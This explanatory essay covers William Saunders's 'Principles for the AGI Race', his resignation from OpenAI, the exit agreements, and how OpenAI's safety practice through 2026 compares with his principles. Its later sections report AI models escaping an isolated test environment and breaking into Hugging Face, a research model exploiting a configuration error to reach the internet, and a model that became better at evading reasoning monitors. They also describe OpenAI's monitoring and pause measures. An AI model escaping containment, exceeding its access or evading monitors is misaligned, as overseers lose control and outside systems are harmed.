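# William Saunders's "Principles for the AGI Race"

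## Who is William Saunders, and why did he write the post?

*Principles for the AGI Race* is an essay by William Saunders, a machine-learning researcher who resigned from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in February 2024. He published it on 30 August 2024, under the username William_S, on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Saunders means an AI system roughly able to do most things a human can. OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI, and several rivals are trying to build it too. Saunders proposes eight rules for people working in this race, then uses them to judge OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and a California AI safety bill.

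Saunders wants his principles to prevent two kinds of mistake. One is a bad gamble, where a company or government risks disaster without enough evidence to justify it. The other is an unnecessary race, where people build a dangerous technology to beat a rival who was never close, or whom nobody tried to negotiate with. In both cases, he admits that he fears action more than inaction, because some failures leave no chance to recover.

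While Saunders worked at OpenAI, he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, to keep Hitler from threatening the world with one. He would then have had to watch the news from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, knowing he bore a small share of the responsibility. He hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who resigned once it was clear that Germany would have no bomb, or like the signatories of Leo Szilárd's petition, who wanted the US government to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb. He is more interested in the position of one scientist inside a very large project than in any likeness between bombs and software.

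That position is also why he wants rules. People could plausibly justify joining the project by its consequences, and dropping the bombs too. Someone who picks whichever action seems likely to turn out best has no protection when their beliefs about the world are wrong, or when the people around them have shaped those beliefs. So Saunders leans towards rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would work out best if others in a similar situation adopted them too. The alternative, act consequentialism, judges each choice by its own results.

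### Three years at OpenAI

According to METR's *William Saunders*, a staff page from a later employer, Saunders has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and worked as a software engineer and machine-learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a research nonprofit, before OpenAI. He joined OpenAI's Alignment team in 2021. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The team later became the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. Its purpose was to find ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us", in OpenAI's words (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned.

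Companies train language models partly by having people judge the output and rewarding the model for what the judges like. If a system becomes more capable than its judges, they may no longer be able to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Saunders regards this as a problem nobody yet knows how to solve, and his research took two approaches to it.

He started with scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise work they could not easily check alone. His group trained language models to write critiques that point out possible flaws in a model's answer. A person then decides whether the flaws are real, which is usually much less work than finding them. The team published its paper on this in June 2022.

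Saunders later studied how language models work internally. The rules by which a model operates emerge in training as an enormous mass of numbers, rather than being written by people. Researchers therefore search for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to some property of the text, such as a mention of a legal contract. There are far too many features for people to label by hand. Saunders refined an idea of his colleague Nick Cammarata into a method for labelling them with a language model. The model is given passages of text and a record of how strongly a feature responded to each word, and it writes a short explanation of what the feature seems to detect. Researchers can then test the explanation by having a model predict the feature's responses from the explanation alone and comparing the prediction with the record. OpenAI published the method in May 2023.

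OpenAI then promoted him to manage a team of four, which tried to understand how features work together on a particular piece of text. This work produced the "transformer debugger" (a transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models). A researcher can use it to investigate why a model produced one word rather than another, trace which internal parts made that word more likely, and alter them to see whether the output changes. OpenAI released it as open-source software on 12 March 2024, almost four weeks after Saunders left.

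Saunders knew the technical problem firsthand and was senior enough to take part in internal arguments about safety policy, but he was not one of the people who decided them. Much of what he writes about OpenAI's leadership is therefore the view of someone who worked under it.

### The resignation

Saunders describes gradually losing confidence. He saw what he took for warning signs in how OpenAI's leaders made decisions about the models they had at the time, proposed ways forward that he would be comfortable with, and felt that those in power ignored him. The principles began in an internal debate over the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, when a senior executive suggested that the company might sometimes want to release a system in the highest risk category.

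On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was reinstated within days and regained his board seat in March 2024. The episode left Saunders doubting both the old board's ability to govern and the good faith of OpenAI's leadership. He gives no incidents to support the second, more serious charge. Some support came later from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive after his removal. Giving evidence in a lawsuit in May 2026, she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her evidence doesn't show what Saunders had seen in 2023, but it makes his distrust harder to attribute to his distance from senior leadership.

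He resigned on 15 February 2024 because, as he told a podcast host, he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). At that point he meant to leave mostly quietly, because some colleagues still thought it worth staying and he did not want to make trouble for them.

At first, Saunders gave no public reasons for resigning. In the first half of May he posted a short notice online as William_S, listing his three years of work and the date he resigned. When a reader asked why he had posted it, he answered, "No comment." Several readers guessed that he had signed a contract that barred him from mentioning the contract itself. They could not have known whether he had, but such contracts did exist.

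### The exit agreements

OpenAI employees received a large part of their pay as equity, a financial stake in the company. Equity "vests" over time, meaning that the employee gradually earns it, and vested equity could easily be worth millions of dollars. When employees left, OpenAI sent them a document that made them choose between keeping their vested equity and being free to criticise the company.

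Those who signed promised never to disparage OpenAI. They also promised to keep the agreement secret, so even admitting it existed would break it, and they accepted liability for any damages from a breach. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity. In two cases that the news site Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee declined to sign and got legal advice anyway. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which draws on Vox's reporting, the company then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling it. The second threat mattered because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, and staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale.

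The secrecy clause did the most to keep the arrangement going. Former staff who said nothing appeared to have no complaints, and current staff didn't know what terms they would face when they left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from shortly after the story broke, estimated that over 500 people might have signed. The true number could be higher, because the estimate relies on an incomplete list of former employees, or lower, because some people on the list may never have signed.

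It is less certain how much criticism the agreements suppressed. One former employee who had signed, and who later worked at METR, replied to that post that they had never considered the risk of losing money. They had assumed that the contract could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had since heard from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable. They thought people were kept quiet more by ordinary confidentiality agreements and by the labs' informal power over anyone who wanted to keep working with them. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought the LessWrong post read one of the clauses too broadly. These replies give reasons to doubt that a single document silenced hundreds of people, but even an unenforceable clause can put pressure on someone who has a week to decide and most of their savings at stake.

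Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, made the agreements public on 17 May 2024, in an article whose central passage Willison (2024) reproduces. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Within days Vox had obtained a set of internal documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But somebody at the company knew it well enough to change tactics when an employee refused, so it can hardly have been forgotten boilerplate.

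On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from their promise not to disparage the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI told some recipients that it was releasing them, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. The email to one man who had left in the company's early years allowed him to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal that he had ever been barred from doing so. He asked OpenAI for permission to reveal it, and OpenAI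 agreed.

Saunders had received one of these agreements himself, and he writes that they "broke my trust completely". Besides the money, he objected to how OpenAI had hidden the terms from current employees, refused to negotiate them, and played the matter down when the story began to come out. He could not imagine such behaviour from an organisation he would trust with a dangerous technology. He credits OpenAI with undoing the arrangement, but points out that it did so only after exposure and considerable pressure.

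He also worried about how the contracts could affect decisions to release models. OpenAI had set up a Safety Advisory Group to advise on whether a model was safe enough to release. Under the old terms, Saunders argues, the company could have fired a member who objected to a release and then used their equity to pressure them into signing, after which neither the public nor the government would have heard about the dispute. The contracts therefore weakened any safeguard that depended on insiders speaking up.

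OpenAI has since closed part of that gap. In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) promises staff that they may report to regulators, Congress or other authorities without telling the company first, and lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a concern worth raising. But the policy discusses protection for going to the media only in an appendix for the European Union, where it applies only in limited circumstances. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) adds that current and former employees must still not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

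### After OpenAI

Saunders does not say in the essay whether he signed. The order of events would fit his having just become free to talk. He said "No comment" in early May, OpenAI's letter came on 23 May, and by 7 June he had appeared on the podcast episode *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (Center for Humane Technology, 2024) as one of the writers of an open letter on employees' "right to warn" the public. He also continued his technical work, publishing a LessWrong post in July on why a common way of scoring explanations of a model's internals is unreliable. He published "Principles for the AGI Race" in August and testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September.

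Saunders writes in the essay that he plans to help build "government or civil society capacity" in his next job and will not join another AI lab. He argues that if all the talent goes to the companies, nobody outside them will understand the technology well enough to take part in decisions about it. He appears to have kept to this plan, at least at first, by joining METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. An older version of his staff page, ARC Evals' *William Saunders* (ARC Evals is METR's former name), lists him as a member of technical staff. METR now lists him as a former member, without giving dates or saying where he went next.

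Saunders joined one more public action against his old employer. On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked a federal court to hear from twelve former OpenAI employees in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that they accused OpenAI in their brief of betraying its nonprofit origins. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) lists Saunders among the twelve. Another of them, Todor Markov, made the remark that reached the headlines, calling Altman a "person of low integrity". The court declined to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then at issue. In May 2026 a jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according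 to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

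## What do the eight principles require, and do they survive the objections?

Saunders wants rules that would have served his imagined physicist well. They should help people find the right information, limit the damage when they are wrong, and tell a necessary race from a "hubristic self-delusion".

One LessWrong commenter liked the principles but thought they needed no special moral theory, because they follow from ordinary act consequentialism once people are humble enough about their own judgement. On this view, anyone who feels sure enough to act alone is probably overconfident, since many clever and devoted people have failed to agree on how to handle AGI.

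The two theories usually lead to the same behaviour, but they differ when someone becomes very sure of themselves. An act consequentialist who feels certain sees little need for humility and may drop the rule, while Saunders thinks the rule matters most in that situation, because people who have been manipulated also feel certain. Humility also works poorly when many people can act independently. If a hundred people could each start a dangerous project and ninety-nine decide against it, the project still goes ahead when the remaining person starts it.

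### Deciding when disaster is possible

Principles 1 and 2 apply to high-risk decisions, meaning choices where there are reasonable arguments that one option could lead to disaster or worse, including human extinction. A decision can count as high-risk even if nobody thinks disaster is likely. Saunders expects AI companies to face many such decisions as their systems improve, each time "rolling the dice" on whether the newest system is dangerous.

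Principle 1 is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress. Saunders accepts that secrecy is sometimes right, but he thinks hiding such a project from one's own legislature requires extremely strong reasons, and that any serious doubt about whether Congress would approve was a reason to tell it. When a risk falls on the whole world, he would ideally also involve people in other countries and ask the public directly.

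Consultation has to stop somewhere, because it takes time and can tip off an enemy. But anyone who limits it for fear of leaks should be able to describe a specific threat, based on current intelligence. They can also ask outsiders about hypothetical cases well in advance, which gives nothing away. At the very least, Saunders wants someone without a conflict of interest to take part, and he means more than money and power. He doesn't trust people who have spent years building something, or making it safe, to think critically about how it could go wrong, so safety researchers like himself can't be the sole judges.

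Raemon, a LessWrong user, wanted principle 1 to be true but doubted it, because broad groups are often confused and settle on the lowest common denominator. Raemon quoted an older post by a member of the LessWrong team, which argues that the larger the group you answer to, the simpler the ethical principles you can act on, because everyone in the group has to understand them. An organisation that tries to answer to "the public" gets misunderstood, so it says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only its PR department speaks. But if the group is too small or too like-minded, nobody notices when you break your word. The post recommends answering to a few trusted people who look closely, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, and letting everyone else see how those people check.

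Saunders largely conceded. He called this part of the essay "pretty under-defined", said he might have been too idealistic, and kept only a weaker demand that people try, however cautiously, to become accountable to more people. Another commenter would replace authority with transparency. This commenter expects other mechanisms to prevent the largest problems if the public knows what the systems can do, how a company decides whether a model is safe, and what it decided.

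Overseers need power as well as judgement, and a small trusted group may not have enough power to enforce its decisions. Saunders had seen this at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board removed Sam Altman but could not uphold the decision. The demand for people without a conflict of interest survives the objections, since auditors would satisfy it, but "as broad as possible" now gives a decision-maker very little guidance.

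Principle 2 is to impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. A developer should set out the costs to the rest of society, examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks, leave a large margin for error and have independent people review the result. Saunders ranks the possible evidence from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the harm is impossible. Nobody can supply one for AI, he thinks, because nobody knows how to state the risks mathematically.
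2. A solid theory that gives precise estimates of the risk, as in nuclear physics. This is probably out of reach for AI too.
3. A safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not cause unacceptable harm. Scientists should broadly accept it, and tests should support it.
4. Extensive tests in which people try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that do bring out danger, followed by a fix from developers who understand the cause well enough to prevent all similar problems.
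6. Tests that bring out danger, followed by a patch for that one behaviour.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes": people have tried the system a little and guess that it is fine.

Saunders calls the sixth kind "unacceptably perilous" where catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a problem cannot know how many similar ones remain. The fourth and ninth kinds are far apart on the list, but in both, nobody has seen the system do anything dangerous. They differ in how hard anyone looked.

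Saunders's example of good evidence is Trinity, the first test of a nuclear bomb, in July 1945. Some scientists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. He writes that calculations had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that it would not, so he can imagine accepting the test. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would likely have been too high.

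Saunders also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader corrected him, saying that the calculations were good but that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking them until the day of the test. The scientists' report, published after Trinity, ends by mentioning "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommending further work. People often quote the sentence before that, which calls it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, to show that the matter was closed.

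The rechecking proves little by itself, since careful people will recheck something they already believe if a mistake would kill everyone. The report's last sentence is harder to dismiss, and Saunders's own standard might have required him to oppose Trinity. The correction weakens his example more than his principle, though. If physicists with a good theory still wanted firmer evidence, AI developers without one are far from having "overwhelming" evidence.

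Saunders says a safety case would ideally show that a system's risk is acceptably low regardless of its benefits. He fears that nobody will understand AI systems, or the world, well enough to show this. His fallback is a safety-benefits analysis, which weighs evidence of risk against evidence of benefit. The benefits include scientific and economic progress and any use of AI to reduce other dangers. He expected this analysis to be fairly easy for the models of 2024, which he thought incapable of serious harm. He wanted outsiders to work out good methods for later models soon, because otherwise companies would write whatever justified their existing plans.

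The fallback is much more permissive than a safety case because it sets no fixed limit on risk. A large enough promised benefit could justify a risk far above 1 in 1,000. Saunders relied on the margin for error to prevent that. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides would not be enough, but that ten times might be.

### The tenfold margin

A LessWrong commenter thought that requiring a tenfold margin of benefit would cripple honest developers, but allowed that the rule might still be a good one. The commenter argued that AI labs protect their technical secrets poorly, so they impose a large risk on everyone just by working on things a reckless rival could steal. A responsible lab could hardly show ten times as much benefit without spending a ruinous amount on security, so if responsible people obeyed the rule, their labs probably wouldn't exist.

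The same commenter imagined a US government project with an 8% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and a Chinese project with a 50% chance. The Chinese team has recently seen an earlier version of its AI try to escape and is taking almost no precautions. If the US project would completely displace the Chinese one, it would remove a 50% risk and add an 8% risk, so the risk removed is about 6 times the risk added. The rule requires at least ten times, so it forbids the US project, and the world faces a 50% risk instead of an 8% one. To satisfy the rule, the Americans would have to cut their project's risk to 5%.

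Even if the US project only halved the chance that the Chinese one finishes, it would still reduce risk overall, removing 25 percentage points and adding 8. The example depends more on the source of the estimates. The commenter stipulates that they rest on the work of third parties who have access to both projects and no stake in either. Saunders proposed his margin for people without such reliable estimates. If the Americans had made both estimates themselves, the true figures might be 25% and 30%, and requiring a wide margin would look sensible.

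Another commenter wanted to drop the number and ask how many people without a conflict of interest had thought hard about the decision, how varied they were and how much they agreed. If the developer had published its safety case and researchers around the world mostly thought the planned precautions were enough, this commenter would be fairly happy to proceed, but would still try for a deal with China first. If only company staff and about ten advisers picked by the government had studied the case, or if large, serious groups still disputed it, the commenter would wonder, "are we the baddies?" The person who gave the 8% example found this reasonable but warned that public discussion is "sometimes very insane", a worry close to Raemon's.

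Saunders withdrew the tenfold margin as a rule about percentage points of existential risk. He said he had mixed up different kinds of decision and that the margin was "sort of a crutch". He now wanted something more like a "95% chance of being net-positive", after allowing for one's own bias, and he remained suspicious of any case where the benefits and harms were nearly equal.

The new standard deals with the commenter's example, because it lets people go ahead if they have good reason to trust the 8% and 50% figures. But the 95% is ambiguous. If it refers to outcomes, the standard allows a gamble with a 5% chance of extinction, which is fifty times the risk he thought too high for Trinity. It makes more sense as confidence in the analysis, meaning there should be at most a 5% chance that an unbiased analysis would advise against going ahead. On that reading, the standard is a useful check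 on wishful thinking, but it still doesn't limit how large a risk people may take.

### Deciding whether to race

The next four principles depend on what counts as a race, and Saunders defines it with two rivals called Alice and Bob. Alice is considering Action X, which would be bad judged by its effects on everyone but her. She thinks it justified anyway, for these reasons:

- Action X makes her more likely to beat Bob, either by reaching some goal first or by coming out ahead in general.
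- The world will be better off if she wins than if Bob does.
- The good of improving her chances outweighs the harm that Action X does.

Alice is then racing, even if she is sure that she won't make Bob go any faster. The definition doesn't depend on speed, and it excludes a company that hurries only to make money. Saunders adds that if staff at a Western AI company think the world would be better off, all else equal, with slower progress towards AGI, then their employer is in a race. This inference is a little hasty, since the employer may sincerely disagree with them about the pace. Saunders accepts that people who reject the label will find the race principles less relevant, and hopes they will still adopt some rules for high-risk decisions.

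Principle 3 is to have an exit strategy. Racers should write down when they would stop, and Saunders names two conditions: they have a big enough lead to slow down safely, or one side has changed so that their own victory matters less. They also need a plan for how to stop. He doesn't think sending everyone home is realistic for an AI lab or would help, but the lab could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and work on products and reliability instead.

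An EA Forum reader suggested going further and holding a special meeting whenever one of the reasons for racing disappears. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and the reader thought it "very poor" how little changed on the Manhattan Project. A meeting might not have been enough, because by then there was another use for the bomb, against Japan, and those present could have adopted that as their new reason. Written conditions offer some protection against this, because others can see when people remove them.

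Principle 4 is to keep accurate intelligence about the race, so as not to "race your own shadow". Saunders suspects that the Allies could have learned sooner that Hitler was not close to an atomic bomb. Published test results show that the race between Western AI labs is fairly close. For China, he says that people who want to race should pay for someone to track what the country is building, rather than rely on vague fear or rough estimates of how fast it could build data centres.

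Researchers now do some of this work in public. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres for Epoch AI, a research group. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the chips below can use. Cottier and Bye estimated that four buildings in Inner Mongolia could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" left in the images by moving fans suggested that buildings were already running, although one had yet to start.

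They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, which together can do the work of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory page for the site, projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

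One site isn't enough to show how far behind a whole country is, but Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed this one. National estimates also show a wide gap in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), an essay by Dan Wang, puts it at roughly seven to one, but puts American labs' models only six to nine months ahead.

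So US and Chinese models are close, but the US has far more computing power. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Freedom Frequency's essay urges Americans to pull further ahead, while Parrack argues that they can slow down without falling behind. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its resources and use the rest for safety and security.

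Saunders writes that a rival who got close largely by copying may be unable to overtake the leader. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for as long as China can steal or imitate US models. If copying is the main reason the rival is close, going faster mainly gives it more to copy, and better security would protect the lead with less risk than going faster.

Principle 5 is to ask how bad it would be if the opponent won, and to balance that against the risks of racing. Saunders thinks some Western labs would handle a dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but he cannot say how much more, and the ranking could change. He fears an authoritarian state with such technology, but he is more afraid that China and the West will both escalate and cut corners on safety.

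The imagined projects with risks of 8% and 50% are a problem for this principle too, since staying out can be more dangerous than racing if the rival is reckless enough. But the example treats both risks as fixed. If Saunders is right that racers cut corners, racing raises both risks, and a US project that has an 8% risk when it takes its time may have a 20% risk when it hurries. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author dispute a different justification, that racing is in a country's own interest, arguing that people who believe this underestimate the risks, overestimate what the racer gains and neglect the alternatives.

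Principle 6 is to seriously try those alternatives. Saunders starts with negotiation, which takes few resources compared with racing and can't succeed unless someone attempts it. He also suggests attracting the rival's scientists. The United States could build the atomic bomb largely because so many of the scientists able to do it preferred to live there, and perhaps it could have hired them all without building a bomb. He wants faster immigration for Chinese AI researchers. According to Freedom Frequency, many already come for the pay and the computing power. Another option is to compete on safety and reliability instead of capability.

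His last alternative is sabotage. The Allies attacked heavy water production in occupied Norway to keep it from Germany, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme at far less cost than the Iraq war. Saunders does not condone sabotaging AI projects today, and would only ever condone it by a government against someone behaving recklessly. Even with those limits, sabotage fits badly with the other principles. A country that expects it has good reason to hide its data centres, which makes the country harder to track and less willing to negotiate.

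One reader asked why the essay ignored weapons, arguing that every government with a large military will invest in AI for war and that no treaty could prevent it. Saunders mentions militarised AI as something that might be worse than sabotage, but he has no rule specifically for armed forces. The reader also thought that such programmes are hard to conceal. If so, a treaty has better prospects than the reader supposed, because each side could check whether the other was complying.

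### Power, and when to leave

Principle 7 is to avoid giving power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein had some power over the atomic bomb when they wrote to warn President Roosevelt that it was possible. They might not have been able to keep the idea secret, but a huge industrial project needs advocates, and they argued for it. By the end they had no say in how the government used the bomb. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

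Szilárd's petition to make the surrender terms public never reached President Truman. As Saunders tells it, the petition went to James F. Byrnes to pass on but was diverted, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, looked for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

This is the least developed of the principles, because Saunders gives no test for accountability. His own example shows why one is needed. Roosevelt was an elected president, and arguably no one in 1939 had a better claim to be accountable. But voters and most of Congress knew nothing about the project, so they could not object to it. That supports the commenter who wanted transparency first.

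Principle 8 is to notice when you can't uphold your own principles. One warning sign is that others keep important information from you or isolate you from power. Another is that nobody corrects bad decisions or seriously considers alternatives. A third is that you don't trust the people in charge and don't see how anyone could hold them to account. Saunders finds it hard to say what to do in that situation, but thinks "the safest default option is to just leave."

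Saunders later softened this in a comment, writing that whether to leave also depends on practical matters, such as how much power you have and whether you have anywhere better to go. He doesn't fault someone who thinks it through, decides that something is wrong and sees no way to change it, though he does find it "somewhat blameworthy" never to ask. The essay doesn't address one drawback of leaving, which is that a person who resigns can no longer object from inside.

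Saunders suggests that people who stay at a lab keep track of what would change their minds. For example, an employee might decide what chance of success a campaign to pause AI development would need before they would resign and support it. This applies principle 3 to a single employee, who sets the conditions for leaving before the pressure to stay becomes too strong.

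## How did Saunders judge OpenAI, Anthropic and SB 1047, and what has happened since?

Saunders first applied the principles to OpenAI, mainly to its Preparedness Framework. In the draft he saw, OpenAI named four dangers to measure in its models: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy (acting without human control), and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The highest grade for each was Critical. For example, a model would be Critical for autonomy if it could do AI research entirely by itself, because it might then improve itself in a runaway cycle.

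Saunders thought most of this was useful, but OpenAI had not written down whether it would release a system it knew to be Critical. A senior executive then asked him whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one, and that question prompted the principles. Such a situation is easy to imagine, since a Critical hacking model might find and fix security flaws before a rival's model could exploit them. But Saunders took the executive to be asking whether OpenAI should be free to endanger the world whenever it thought that was right.

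Saunders and several colleagues urged OpenAI to promise not to release systems rated High or Critical risk unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI agreed, and he gives it some credit for that. The framework it published in December 2023 includes this promise. OpenAI would score each model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and could keep developing one only if that score was High or lower.

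Saunders still objected that the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The published framework does give the chief executive that power, but it also lets the board reverse the chief executive's decision, which Saunders leaves out. After November 2023 he had little reason to count on the board, and the exit agreements could have silenced an adviser who left after being overruled. He also saw no clear role for outsiders, which principle 1 requires. OpenAI did provide for independent audits of its test results, but the auditors would have no vote on whether to release a model.

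On racing, he wrote that he saw no serious attempt to follow principles 3 to 6 while OpenAI's plans grew "grander and grander". He later corrected this to say that there had been one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative to racing, which deserved partial credit. He didn't say what it was. He also mentioned the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI and help it instead, but he thought this mostly unrealistic.

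By August 2024 many or all of the people who had spoken up about Critical systems had left, and OpenAI had moved the head of its Preparedness team to other work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### OpenAI releases a Critical system

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion and replaced the risk score given after safeguards with a less definite test. The company may now release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and one rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, although a board committee oversees them.

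OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, tell the public, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Relaxing them in response to a rival is racing in Saunders's sense, but the policy respects principle 4 because OpenAI has to check what the rival has done before reacting.

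The executive's hypothetical became real on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule this out.

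The 2023 promise allowed such a release if safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI did add some safeguards. It planned to restrict the strongest hacking abilities to a group of testers at first, then extend access for defensive work. OpenAI also argues that there are benefits. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. Principle 2 would still require OpenAI to put that argument to independent reviewers.

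The safeguards have to keep working, because the model remains capable of the dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's next models give some reason for concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the safety document that OpenAI published with them in November. Both models are at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first that OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with forbidden requests), so it adjusted which requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

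Changing the refusals after a bad test looks a lot like the patching Saunders ranked sixth among his kinds of evidence. OpenAI has several other layers of protection, so one weak layer doesn't mean the release was reckless, but the evidence falls well short of "overwhelming".

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has also slowed down more than once. In July 2026, some of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

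In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

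A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now trains research models without live internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. Models must pass a safety review before employees can use them outside the research environment, and another before public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

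OpenAI gave something up by pausing, and the pauses are better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. They only partly satisfy principle 3, though, because Saunders wanted people to write down the conditions for stopping in advance, and OpenAI stopped both times because something had already gone wrong. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

Astra is a better example. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development in August because the Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for a model that might be Critical. The rule predated the model, and it made the company pause work it would otherwise have continued. Saunders and his colleagues had argued for this kind of rule, and it was still having some effect almost three years later.

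OpenAI now wants safety cases as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability can bring surprises. Such a case could rank third on Saunders's list if scientists broadly accepted it, but only eighth if nobody outside OpenAI had read it.

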